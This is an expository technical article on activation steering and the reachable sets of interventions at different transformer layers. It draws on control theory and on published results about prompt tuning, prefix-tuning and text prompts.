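# Which model behaviors can be reached from a given intervention point

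## Layers, interventions and reachable sets

An activation intervention changes the numbers inside a neural network while it runs, without changing its weights. In a language model, this usually means adding a vector to the model's internal state at some layer. Researchers do this to shift the tone of a text, to make a model refuse or stop refusing, or to find out what a layer contributes. The intervention point consists of the layer, the position or positions in the text, and the generation steps at which they make the change.

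In control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems through their inputs, the reachable set is the set of outcomes that someone can bring about in a given system through a given input. For a language model, the question is whether some behaviors cannot be reached from some layers, whatever steering vector one chooses, and so whether it is better to intervene early (upstream) or late (downstream) in the computation. There is no general answer yet. In *When control meets large language models*, a review of work that joins the two fields, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) observe that activation-level methods still lack a formal theory of reachability. Proofs and experiments give partial answers, and understanding them requires some terms from both fields.

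### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. It then passes these vectors, one per token position, through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 96 layers.

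*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its own result back, so the stream after layer 20 is the token's initial vector plus everything the first twenty layers have added. The stream computes nothing itself. Whatever one layer writes stays there until a later layer writes something that cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. The additive design is convenient for interventions because a vector that a researcher adds at layer 20 enters the sum just as a layer's output does, and the later layers receive only the sum.

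A layer has two parts, attention and a small network called a multilayer perceptron. Attention moves information between positions. Three learned matrices compute a query, a key and a value from the stream at each position. The dot product of the query at position t with the key at position s gives a score, where s is either t or an earlier position. A function called softmax turns the scores for t into weights that sum to one. The layer then applies one more matrix to the weighted sum of the values and adds the result to the stream at t. The multilayer perceptron works on each position separately. In the usual design, both parts first rescale what they read to a standard size, without rescaling the stream itself.

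After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, called a logit, per vocabulary token. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It stores the keys and values of all earlier positions, so each new run computes only the newest position.

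### What a change at one point can touch

Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual stream at position t after layer ℓ, with h(0, t) the token's initial vector. Suppose someone adds a vector v to h(20, 6) while a 32-layer model processes a ten-token prompt. The model's architecture alone determines where the effects can appear.

| Place | Can it change? | Route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positions 1–5, all layers | No | Attention never draws on later positions |
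| Position 6, layers 20–32 | Yes | Straight up the stream |
| Positions 7–10, layers 21–32 | Yes | Attention from layer 21 upward draws on position 6 |
| Positions 6–10, layers below those | No | They depend only on unchanged vectors |
| Position 11 onward, layers 21–32 | Yes | Attention to the stored keys and values |
| Position 11 onward, layers 0–20 | Only if an emitted token differs | The new token's initial vector |

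The first row can be expressed with the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output number of a computation changes when each input number changes slightly. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) describes a transformer's Jacobian between token positions as block lower-triangular. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so every entry for the effect of a change at one position on an earlier position is zero.

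The last row makes layers unequal over a longer text. Attention carries information from a position to later positions only upward, to higher layers. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) identifies the token that the model emits as the only channel back down. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a stream vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits of memory. Most of those bits may carry nothing useful, but the gap is still wide. Within one run, a change after layer 20 of 32 can therefore affect only the remaining twelve layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) derives its limits from the same fact, that information climbs at most as many steps as there are layers and the model gets further depth only by producing a token and taking it back in as input.

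An intervention applied only while the model processes the prompt can still shape the answer, because the altered keys and values in the upper layers stay cached and every later token can attend to them. A vector added after the final layer at position 6 has no effect on the answer, since no attention remains to carry it to the position where the model picks the next token. If the vector is added at position 10 instead, it changes the logits for one token and affects the rest of the answer only through whichever token is chosen.

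### Writing to activations and reading from them

The vectors that researchers add are called steering vectors, and the commonest recipe for making one is a difference of means. Collect prompts that show some property, say cheerful sentences, and prompts that show its opposite. Run the model on all of them, record the residual stream at layer L, average each group, and subtract:

v = mean of h(L, t) over the cheerful prompts − mean of h(L, t) over the gloomy ones

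The difference-of-means method then adds αv to the stream on new prompts, where α sets the strength. Nosrati and colleagues contrast this with a second method, in which an optimizer adjusts the vector until the model writes in the target style. The difference of means requires only two averages, which partly explains its popularity.

A linear probe reads activations instead of changing them. It is a simple classifier or regression, w · h(L, t) + c, with weights w and a constant c fitted to activations with known labels (toxic or harmless, for example). Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) use the same device in *Controllable AI* and call it a sensor. The weight vector w has the same dimensions as a steering vector, so people also add it to the stream, but even if the probe is accurate, adding w may not change the model's behavior.

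The logit lens reads the residual stream with less computation. It applies the unembedding directly to the stream at a middle layer, skipping all the layers above, to show which token already scores highest there.

Patching copies an activation from one run, layer or position into another to test its effect. *Future Lens* (2023) takes the hidden state at the last token of one text, at layer ℓ, and puts it into the same layer at the last token of an unrelated prompt, "Please, tell me something about". If that one vector already holds what the model needs for the coming words, the second run should continue with "New York City", as the first would have. Patching replaces a vector and steering adds one, but replacing h with h′ is the same as adding h′ − h. Patching is distinct because h′ comes from a real run, so the later layers receive a kind of vector that the model itself produces.

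### Reachability and Kalman's test

Control theory describes a system by its state (everything about the present that bears on the future), its input (what the controller may set), its dynamics (the rule that turns the present state and input into the next state) and its output (what one measures). The simplest interesting case is linear and moves in discrete steps:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

Here x is the state, u is the input, and A and B are fixed matrices. The system is controllable if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite number of steps.

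Rudolf Kalman's rank condition shows, without any search, whether a linear system is controllable. An input u at the last step contributes Bu to the final state. An input one step earlier is also multiplied by A, so it contributes ABu, and an input two steps earlier contributes A²Bu. The system is controllable exactly when the columns of B, AB, A²B, ..., Aⁿ⁻¹B together span all n dimensions of the state. Higher powers of A add no new directions.

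Take a state of two numbers, a and b, and one input that adds to a:

a(k+1) = a(k) + u(k)

b(k+1) = b(k)

Now B is the column (1, 0), and AB is also (1, 0), so the two span only a line. Starting from (0, 0), the input can produce any value of a, but b stays at zero however large the input is and however many steps it runs. If the second rule becomes b(k+1) = b(k) + a(k), so that a feeds into b, then AB becomes (1, 1) and the columns span the plane. The inputs u(0) = 2 and u(1) = 3 then take the system from (0, 0) to (5, 2) in two steps.

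But suppose the controller of this second system can act only once in those two steps. Acting at the first step reaches the points (u, u), a diagonal line, while acting at the second reaches the points (u, 0), a horizontal line. The system and the input are the same in both cases, so the timing alone determines which states are reachable. This is roughly a two-dimensional version of choosing which layer to intervene on.

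### Language models as controllable systems

Applying these ideas to a language model first requires defining its state. Early work used text rather than activations. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) defined the state as the window of recent tokens and the input as what the user types, with each step of the dynamics appending a token. Because almost every string of tokens is gibberish, they considered only meanings, defined as classes of sentences that a trained classifier treats as equivalent. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text leads to it almost surely in finitely many steps.

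In their simplified conversation, the user and the model alternate token by token. The user chooses their own tokens in the window directly but can get each of the model's tokens only by arranging the context. A necessary condition for controlling the last few tokens is therefore that the model's next-token function is surjective, meaning that even with the most recent tokens held fixed, every token in the vocabulary is the response to some earlier context. Their sufficient condition is stronger and requires a one-to-one correspondence between the next token and a single token of the context, with the rest held fixed. They conclude that a well-trained chatbot is controllable over meanings, and point out that both designers and adversaries can use this control.

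The conclusion depends heavily on the postulate that a well-trained model maps meanings to meanings almost one-to-one, and this postulate already contains much of the conclusion. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), who present Apple's *GenCtrl* toolkit for measuring controllability, object that theories of this kind often need impractical assumptions. They keep the control-theoretic frame but drop the assumptions about the model's inner workings. They measure time in dialogue turns, allow the input to be a prompt or a steering vector, and use sampling instead of proof.

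In both schemes the network itself stays a sealed box. The step that matters for layers is to let depth play the part of time. Amo Alonso and Pavone write the stack of layers as a system whose state is the activation and whose dynamics are the next layer:

h(ℓ+1) = layer ℓ+1 applied to h(ℓ) + u(ℓ)

Without an input u, the prompt determines everything that follows in that run. If we treat each layer as a time step, a steering vector at layer L is an input that is zero at every step except L. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) also treats layer k as time step k, with an input at each layer.

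The analogy is good, but Kalman's test does not carry over as it stands. Each layer has its own nonlinear dynamics, and the computation ends at the last layer, which leaves no extra time for a slow effect to build up. Amo Alonso and Pavone concede that exact analysis of the undisturbed flow is largely infeasible. The controller also has more power here than in the two-dimensional example, where the input pushed only one of the two coordinates. An unrestricted steering vector has as many dimensions as the stream at that position, so it can set h(L, t) to any value. Reaching a given state at the intervention point is therefore trivial, and the difficulty lies entirely in how the remaining layers transform that state.

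A small intervention v at L changes the logits by approximately Jv, where J is the product of the Jacobians of all the layers above L and the unembedding. If J maps most directions to nearly zero, small interventions at L can move the logits in only a few directions. This is the closest analogue of Kalman's rank condition, and it holds only near the run where J is computed.

Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, applied this kind of linearized analysis to two toy networks, with four and six hidden units, using Gramians. Kalman's rank test determines whether a direction is reachable, and a Gramian also measures how far a given amount of input moves the state in that direction. In the smaller network, the same small change in the input moved the most responsive hidden unit about ten times as far as the least responsive one. These figures varied with the input, so no single figure describes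 the network. Moon did not test a language model. The method would also need changes before it could compare layers, because it treats only the last hidden layer as affecting the output, when a push at the first hidden layer also reaches the output through the second.

### Four choices that fix a reachable set

Take a prompt x and an intervention point p, that is, a layer L with its positions and generation steps. Let M(x, p, v) be what the model produces when someone adds v at p, and let b be the function that measures the behavior of interest in it. To keep chance out of the definition, let the model always take its top-scoring token. Then the reachable set is

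R(x, p, V) = { b(M(x, p, v)) : v in V }

where V is the collection of vectors that one allows. It is tempting to read R as a fact about layer L. But two people can compute it for the same layer of the same model, get different sets, and both be right, because the formula leaves four things open.

The reachable set depends partly on V, the set of vectors the controller may add. V may contain every direction of the residual stream, or only the multiples of a single difference-of-means vector. With a single vector, the controller can change only its coefficient, which moves the logits along a curve in a space of 100,000 dimensions, however nonlinear the later layers are. Failing to reach a behavior this way is therefore only weak evidence that it can't be reached from that layer. V may also contain rules instead of fixed vectors. The controller that Amo Alonso and Pavone describe reads a feature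 with a probe, adds nothing while the reading stays inside a chosen band, and otherwise adds the shortest vector that brings the reading back into the band.

The size budget limits how long v may be. Without a limit, v can swamp everything else in the stream, because later layers rescale what they read, and the text tends to become incoherent. Researchers usually set the limit relative to the activation, as in ‖v‖ ≤ ε‖h(L, t)‖. Whether the limit is relative or absolute can decide a comparison between layers. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a study of steering with features from a sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits activations into many candidate directions), the typical length of the stream in a two-billion-parameter model was about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. The same steering coefficient therefore pushed about 2.5 times harder at layer 24, and steerability dropped sharply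 there, which the paper attributes to the loss of coherent text under the stronger push. With ε at one tenth, the budget would be 7.5 at layer 22 and 18.8 at layer 24. A vector of the same absolute length at both layers would instead be a smaller fraction of the activation at layer 24. Neither convention is neutral, so readers need to know which one the experimenters used to interpret a result about layers.

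Reachability also depends on whether the same vector must be used for every prompt. Suppose that at some layer a vector makes the model refuse any request and its negative makes the model answer any request. Both refusing and answering are then reachable on each prompt. If v may depend on the prompt, it is easy to make the model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, but whoever picks the vectors has already separated the two kinds. If v must be the same for all prompts, the difference in behavior has to come from how v combines with what is already in the residual stream. There may be no v that produces this difference, even though the desired response to each prompt is reachable separately.

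The last component is the behavior, the function b. It can be the next token, the sentiment of a whole paragraph, or a rule that links many prompts to their proper answers, and the fact that one of these is easy to reach is little evidence that the others are. Cheng and colleagues call this function the readout map. It can be as simple as the length of the output string, or it can be a formality score between 0 and 1. For the formality score they have to add a tolerance, because a model can produce only countably many texts and therefore cannot reach most scores exactly. They can then test whether the model gets within, say, 0.05 of the target.

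Controllability also requires that the outcomes be reachable from every starting state. For a set of prompts, this means taking the intersection of their reachable sets, which excludes an outcome if the intervention fails to produce it on even one prompt. Amo Alonso and Pavone call this strict requirement brittle and instead accept outcomes that are reachable from a stated share of starting contexts, nine in ten in their worked example.

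## What can be proved about the reach of each layer

Three results about layers follow from the definition of R(x, p, V) by short, elementary arguments that do not come from any published paper. The results differ on whether an early or a late layer reaches more, because each lets the controller use a different set of vectors. Published theorems add limits that hold for every layer, and further limits for vectors placed in front of the prompt.

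### A free vector for each prompt

Take a prompt x of T tokens and two layers, L and a later one, L′. The controller may add any vector at the last position, may pick a new one for each prompt, and has no size budget. The behavior is the next token. Under these conditions, every token that is reachable from L is also reachable from L′:

R(x, (L, T), all vectors) ⊆ R(x, (L′, T), all vectors)

Any effect of adding a vector v to h(L, T) can be reproduced by adding a vector to h(L′, T) at a later layer L′. Adding v changes the last position's vector at layer L′ from h(L′, T) to some h*. Positions 1 to T − 1 are unchanged, because attention never draws on later positions. In a run without v, adding w = h* − h(L′, T) to the last position at layer L′ therefore gives the same vectors at every position. The two runs are identical from layer L′ upward, so they end in identical logits and the same next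 token.

The later layer can also reach strictly more tokens. Suppose a layer between L and L′ adds 1 − a to some coordinate a of the stream, so the coordinate is always 1 afterward. Any change to a at L then disappears, while a vector at L′ can set the coordinate to anything. The two layers reach the same tokens if each part of a layer turns h into h + f(h), where f is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two vectors by at least some fixed factor. Every vector at L′ then comes from exactly one vector at L.

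The proof fails if v is added at an earlier position s, because attention in layers L+1 to L′ may already have copied part of the change from s to later positions. A vector at (L′, s) can reproduce the state at s, but not what those layers wrote elsewhere. For example, a model completing "The capital of France is" could use attention at layer 15 to move the needed information from "France" to the last position, with no later layer drawing on "France" again. A vector added at "France" after layer 10 could then change the answer, but no vector added there after layer 20 could, however large. To restore the nesting, the controller would have to write to every position from s to T at layer L′.

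A similar problem arises even at the last position when the model generates more than one token. Adding v at L changes the keys and values that layers L+1 to L′ store for position T, but adding w at L′ does not. The first new token is the same in both runs, but later tokens attend to the stored keys and values and may differ. The nesting holds again if the controller can add a new vector at every generation step, because it can then set each new position's activation after layer L′ to its value in the run with v.

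So for a single next token, if the vector can be chosen freely, there is no reason in principle to intervene early. However, the vector w may have to be much longer than v, and the proof's method for finding w requires running the upstream intervention first.

### One vector for every prompt

In practice, people usually add the same steering vector for every prompt. The behavior they want to reach is then often a rule that links prompts to answers, and for rules the ranking of layers by reach can reverse.

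Suppose the stream holds two numbers: x, which is +1 or −1 depending on the prompt, and m, which is always 1. A layer multiplies them to get z = xm, and the model answers "yes" if z is positive and "no" if it is negative. Here x can represent whether a statement is true, and m an instruction to answer truthfully. Adding −2 to m before this layer changes it to −1, so z becomes −x and the model gives the opposite answer to every prompt.

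Downstream, the controller can only add a constant c to z, which gives 1 + c for one kind of prompt and −1 + c for the other. Swapping the two answers would require 1 + c < 0 and −1 + c > 0, so c would have to be both below −1 and above 1. No c can do this, although a large enough c makes the two answers equal.

| Answer to x = +1, answer to x = −1 | Constant added to (x, m), before the product | Constant added to z, after it |
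| --- | --- | --- |
| yes, no | (0, 0) | 0 |
| yes, yes | (2, 0) | 2 |
| no, no | (−2, 0) | −2 |
| no, yes | (0, −2) | none |

An upstream vector that may change both x and m therefore reaches all four rules, while a downstream constant reaches three. If the upstream vector may change only m, it reaches just the first and last rules in the table, and each intervention point then reaches at least one rule that the other does not.

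This does not contradict the nesting result. A controller with access to x can still swap the answers by intervening at z, adding −2 when x is +1 and +2 when x is −1. A rule that takes z as input and adds −2z can also swap them.

The example carries over to the last layer of a real transformer. Let u_A and u_B be the rows of the unembedding for tokens A and B, and let h be the final vector. The model scores A above B when the gap (u_A − u_B) · h is positive. Adding a constant c to h changes this gap by (u_A − u_B) · c, which is the same number on every prompt. Suppose the model answers A to one prompt and B to another, so the gap is positive on the first and negative on the second. Swapping the answers would require a negative change on the first prompt and a positive change on the second, so no single number can do both. If the unembedding has no bias term, the result still holds when the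 vector is rescaled before the unembedding, because rescaling divides the gap by a positive number and doesn't change its sign. Adding a constant vector after the last layer therefore cannot swap all of a model's "yes" and "no" answers.

In earlier layers, the effect of a constant intervention can depend on the prompt, because attention multiplies queries by keys and the multilayer perceptrons are nonlinear. Fewer of these operations follow a later intervention, which tends to limit how much its effect can vary with the prompt, and trained models do show this kind of limit in their late layers. But intervening earlier does not always extend reach. A constant intervention has no effect if a later layer overwrites the coordinate it changes, and a controller cannot push m before the model has computed it.

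### What a size budget changes

The nesting result also applies to small changes. Adding a small vector v to the activations at layer L changes the logits by approximately J_L v, where J_L is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to those activations. For a later layer L′, the chain rule gives J_L = J_L′ D, where D is the Jacobian of the layers between L and L′, so adding Dv at L′ has the same first-order effect on the logits as adding v at L. This means the rank of J_L, which is the number of independent directions in which the logits can move, cannot exceed the rank of J_L′.

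Rank measures how many independent directions an intervention can move the outputs in, but not how far. The layers between L and L′ may stretch v, making Dv much longer than v, so when the size of the intervention is limited, the earlier layer can reach some outputs that the later one can't. Suppose there are two outputs, D is the matrix diag(5, 0), and everything after L′ is the identity. With vectors of length at most 1, an upstream intervention can move the first output by up to 5 but can't move the second. A downstream intervention can move the outputs anywhere within a circle of radius 1. Only the upstream intervention can therefore move the first output by 3, and only the downstream one can move the second by 0.5. The upstream intervention has lower rank but higher gain, which is the factor by which the remaining layers stretch the intervention vector.

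This advantage depends on an absolute budget. If the stream is five times as long at L′ as at L, a budget proportional to the activation's length allows a downstream vector of length 5, and the downstream circle then contains everything the upstream vector can reach. Streams tend to get longer with depth, as in the two-billion-parameter model described earlier.

A more practical quantity is the cost of one particular change. Suppose token B has the top score and leads token A by g. Let q_L be the gradient of A's score minus B's score with respect to the stream at L. To first order, the shortest vector that closes the gap points along q_L and has length

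g / ‖q_L‖

or, as a share of the activation, g / (‖q_L‖ ‖h(L, T)‖). Say the gap is 6. At an early layer with a gradient of length 0.3 and a stream of length 100, the cost is 20, or 20% of the activation. At a later layer with a gradient of length 0.1 and a stream of length 250, the cost is 60, or 24%. The later layer is three times as expensive in absolute terms and only slightly more expensive in relative terms.

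Kalman's rank condition cannot replace this calculation, because a free steering vector can already set the stream to any value at the intervention point, so every layer satisfies the condition. Comparing the ranks of the J matrices does not help much either. The unembedding limits all of them to at most the width of the stream, and each layer's Jacobian is the identity plus another matrix, a sum that has full rank except by coincidence. A direction with a gain of 10 and one with a gain of 0.00001 each add one to the rank. The gain could distinguish layers, so researchers measure Jacobians in trained models. However, many steering vectors are too large for this linear approximation.

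### Tokens that no layer can reach

The next token depends only on the final vector at the last position, whichever layer or position someone intervenes on. If no final vector can give a token the highest logit, no intervention that leaves the unembedding alone can make it the model's top prediction. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) calls such tokens unargmaxable and searches for them in 150 public models.

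Tokens that can never win (have a higher logit than every other token) can exist because the vocabulary is much larger than the stream is wide. Suppose the final vector h has two dimensions and the unembedding rows for three tokens are (2, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). These rows sum to zero, so the three logits also sum to zero, and at least one of them is positive unless h is zero. A fourth token whose row is (0, 0) always has logit 0, so it never wins. In general, a token cannot win if its row lies inside the convex hull of the other rows, meaning that its row is a weighted average of theirs. Its logit is then the same weighted average of their logits, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Grivas and colleagues credit this explanation to earlier work by Demeter, Kimmel and Downey.

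To test a token, their program first tries the token's own row as the final vector. If another token scores higher, the program reflects the vector across the boundary between the two tokens and tries again. If it hasn't found a suitable vector after 2,500 steps, linear programming, an exact method, determines whether one exists.

None of the seven language models, which were versions of BERT, RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa and GPT-2, had an unargmaxable token. The program checked them in fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Of the 143 translation models, 13 had at least one unargmaxable token, all from a single family of 32 models with 512-dimensional final vectors. The affected tokens were mostly stray characters and noise, and only two were recognizable word stems. Grivas and colleagues also report that, with random weights and 10,000 tokens, they expect no unargmaxable tokens once the vector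 has more than about 30 dimensions. Current language models have thousands of dimensions, so the problem is probably negligible in them too, though the study did not include models of that size.

The search also showed that the size of the final vector can affect which token wins when the unembedding has a bias term. Without one, only the vector's direction matters. A bias term can confine a token's winning vectors to a bounded region, and the network may be unable to produce any vector inside it. Grivas and colleagues therefore limited every coordinate to between −100 and 100.

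For most purposes, then, the last layer can reach every next token. The same is not true of richer behaviors, such as ranking the tokens. In a two-dimensional example with four tokens, only 12 of the 24 possible rankings can occur, so a controller who cares about the order of the runners-up faces limits even when any token can be made the top choice. An unargmaxable token can never be the top choice, but software that samples from the probabilities can still emit it occasionally.

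### Constant vectors in front of the input

The earliest place to intervene is in front of the prompt. Prompt tuning puts a few trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, before the input at layer 0 and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Prefix-tuning, which Li and Liang introduced in *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), supplies such vectors for the extra positions at every layer. Both methods use an optimizer to fit the vectors to examples of a task, then use the same vectors for every input. The vectors are constants in the sense of the x-and-m example, and the whole network comes after them.

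In a suitable network, a single soft-prompt vector can select any rule from a one-token input to a one-token answer. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) proves this by constructing a one-layer transformer in which the vector stores the desired answers as a list of numbers and the network looks up the entry for the user's token. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^V such rules, and a one-token text prompt can select at most V of them.

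*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for whole sequences. For any error tolerance, there is a single transformer that can approximate every function in a broad class when only the soft prompt is changed. The class consists of Lipschitz functions, whose output changes at a limited rate as the input changes. The proof divides the inputs and outputs into a fine grid, numbers all the functions on that grid, and uses the prompt to encode the number of the desired function. Both theorems show that acting at layer 0 is no obstacle in itself, but because they are about purpose-built networks, they provide little information about what a given trained model will do.

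For a fixed network the results are mostly negative. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues take a single transformer layer and construct two training examples that end in the same token, x₀. No soft prompt of any length fits both. Attention at x₀ produces a mixture of two terms, one from the example's own tokens and one from the prompt:

attention output = λ · (term from the example) + μ · (term from the prompt)

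The weights λ and μ are positive and can differ between the examples, but the direction of the prompt's term is the same in both. To hit the first target, this term must lie in one cone of directions, and to hit the second, in another. The examples are chosen so that the two cones do not meet. In an experiment with ten-dimensional tokens, lengthening the prompt reduced the error only up to a point. LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to the weights, brought the error below 10⁻¹⁰.

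Two more of their theorems describe limits on soft prompts. For a single layer and any n smaller than the token dimension, some dataset of n examples requires at least n soft-prompt tokens. In a deep network, if every attention block and every multilayer perceptron is a contraction, the network as a whole is invertible. Two different inputs then never give the same output, so no soft prompt can make the network fit a dataset in which they do. Whether the attention blocks are guaranteed to be contractions depends on how large the prompt vectors are, so large vectors may avoid this limit. This is consistent with an observation on LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, that the size of the prompt kept growing during prompt tuning until the training loss leveled off. The evidence is only suggestive, since prompts might grow for other reasons.

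### Can a prefix change what a model attends to?

Petrov and colleagues make a more general claim about trained models, which other researchers have disputed. Consider an attention head whose output at some position is t, a weighted average of value vectors. Put one prefix vector s in front, and suppose that it receives a share a of the attention. Softmax weights must sum to one, so every other weight shrinks by the factor 1 − a, and the output becomes

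t′ = (1 − a) t + a W_V s

where W_V is the head's value matrix. If the head gave weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three words, and the prefix takes half the attention, the weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Their ratios stay the same. The prefix adds a vector in the fixed direction W_V s, and the input can influence only how much of it the head adds. A prefix of n vectors allows n such directions, though in practice the attention hardly varied across the prefix positions from one input to another, so prefixes made little use of the extra freedom.

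Petrov and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a small transformer trained to sort numbers in ascending order. Fine-tuning all the weights taught it to sort in descending order. Prefix-tuning did not, and the attention head still attended to the smallest numbers first. They conclude that prefixes can bring out or combine skills a model already has but may fail on tasks that need new attention patterns. In a workshop version of the paper, they called soft prompts and prefixes "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, but they changed "strictly" to "potentially" in the April 2024 version.

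In a reply, *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the claim holds for shallow transformers but fails for deep ones. They tuned prefixes for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, removed the prefix positions from the last layer's attention weights, and rescaled the rest. The resulting patterns were visibly different from the original model's, though they show only one input from each of two datasets. They also compared the vectors at layer 18 of the Qwen model before and after tuning, on a similarity scale where 1 means no change. The similarity was 0.88 for a prefix of 16 vectors, 0.80 for a prefix of 64, and 0.998 for LoRA. This measures how far the internal vectors moved, and only indirectly measures attention.

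The two positions are compatible. The formula for t′ follows from algebra and holds in any single layer, whatever vectors enter it. In the first layer these vectors do not depend on the prefix, so the ratios cannot change, and Petrov and colleagues confirmed this on LLaMA's first layer. But the added direction alters the stream at the input's own positions, and the second layer computes its queries and keys from the altered stream. From the second layer on, the prefix can therefore change the attention between ordinary words, so the first-layer theorem does not prove a limit on what a deep model can learn.

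Wang, Chen and colleagues offer another reason for the poor results of prefixes. If a is large, (1 − a)t shrinks and the output depends less on the particular input. If a is small, as with a short prefix and a long input, the prefix has little effect. They tested LLaMA2-7B-Chat on reasoning about dates, with six possible answers and one training example of each. It scored 21.3% with prefix-tuning and 67.4% with LoRA. Their own method, which removes the trade-off by adding a trained function of the query outside the softmax, scored 71.2%. This supports their explanation, but the added function is also more flexible than a prefix, which could also account for the improvement over prefix-tuning.

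### Limits of text prompts and of pretraining

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves the same trade-off for a single prompt of ordinary text that must serve a whole set of queries. When the answers are much longer than the prompt, the prompt barely changes the average loss per token, because its influence fades as the answer grows. When the prompt is much longer than the query and answer together, the model assigns nearly the same probability to an answer for any two queries with the same length and last token. In some transformers, a prompt whose length grows in proportion to the answer avoids both problems.

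Yu and colleagues also prove that for certain sets of queries, no transformer is fully controllable by text. For any transformer, there is some set of answers that no shared prompt of reasonable (polynomial) length can produce with a small loss. The proof uses two queries whose outputs become more alike as the prompt lengthens. It requires answers of unlimited length, because a purpose-built transformer can produce any set of answers up to a fixed length. They see no conflict with the universality theorems, which assume soft prompts or specially constructed networks. Deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely.

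The behaviors a prompt can reach depend on pretraining as well as architecture. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict the flips of coins, each with its own randomly chosen bias. An ideal predictor for this task keeps a probability distribution over the possible biases and updates it after every flip. They then searched for a prefix of soft-prompt vectors that would make the network predict optimally for a new target. Six vectors were enough for a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. When the target was equally likely to be a 20% coin or an 80% coin, even 25 vectors were not enough, but tuning the weights worked.

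The proposed explanation is that a prefix acts like earlier flips in the input. Starting from a uniform distribution, any sequence of flips leaves a distribution with one peak, and the two-coin target needs two. This argument covers only prefixes made of real flips. Soft-prompt vectors can put the network into states that no sequence of flips produces, so the evidence that they have the same limit is experimental. In an untrained transformer with random weights, however, a soft prompt came fairly close to the two-coin optimum, although its predictions got worse quickly on sequences longer than those used in tuning. The architecture alone therefore doesn't seem to prevent the trained network from reaching that optimum.

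### Before or after the input

Li and Liang compared positions experimentally, which the expressiveness theorems do not do. They trained GPT-2 to turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences, placing the trainable vectors either before the table or between the table and the sentence, which they call infix-tuning. The vectors act at every layer in both cases, so the experiment compares positions in the text, not layers.

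| Placement | BLEU score |
| --- | --- |
| Before the table, all layers | 69.7 |
| After the table, all layers, 1 vector | 67.9 |
| After the table, all layers, 10 vectors | 67.2 |
| After the table, all layers, 20 vectors | 66.7 |
| Before the table, layer 0 only, 1 vector | 48.1 |
| Before the table, layer 0 only, 10 vectors | 62.2 |
| Before the table, layer 0 only, 20 vectors | 61.9 |

Li and Liang attribute the advantage of placing vectors before the table to causal order. Vectors there can change how the model processes both the table and the sentence, while vectors after the table can influence only the sentence. The explanation is plausible, but the difference is just two or three points on one task in BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written sentences, and adding more vectors after the table did not close the gap.

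The larger gap is between vectors at all layers and vectors at layer 0 only. A full prefix can imitate any soft prompt of the same length by copying the vectors that the model computes from the soft prompt at each layer, and it has many more free parameters. The layer-0 version is also harder to optimize, since its effect has to travel through the whole network. The gap is therefore not evidence against acting early. A fair test of depth would give the controller the same number of free parameters at one layer at a time, which Li and Liang did not try.

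## What prompts can reach, and how changed activations differ

A text prompt is the most upstream intervention. It acts at layer 0, like a soft prompt, but each of its vectors must be the model's stored embedding of some token. The model computes all later activations itself, whereas a steering vector can move the residual stream anywhere. What prompts can reach is therefore a natural baseline for interventions at other layers. A 2026 theorem shows that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt could produce, but this doesn't imply that it also produces behavior that no prompt could.

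### Searching over short prompts

The theory of Soatto and colleagues covers only meaningful sentences, but Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, allow any string of tokens, including gibberish. They fix a starting text x₀, put a prompt in front of it, and let the model continue with its top-scoring tokens. The reachable output set contains every output y that some prompt makes the model produce immediately after x₀. A model would be fully controllable if this set contained every possible token sequence for every starting text. Nobody can test that directly, so they also define a measurable version for a given collection of pairs (x₀, y). A model is k-ε controllable if, for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the pairs, some prompt of at most k tokens makes it produce y after x₀.

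When prompts have a maximum length, a counting argument proves that most long outputs are unreachable. Falcon-7b, one of the models in the study, has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, or 2¹⁶. There are about 2¹⁶⁰ prompts of up to ten tokens and 2¹⁷⁶ possible answers of eleven tokens. Each prompt leads to one answer from a given x₀, so at most about one eleven-token answer in 65,000 is reachable. Cheng and colleagues prove the general rule that a deterministic model cannot reach more outputs than there are inputs. This counting limit does not apply to a steering vector made of real numbers, because it can take infinitely many values.

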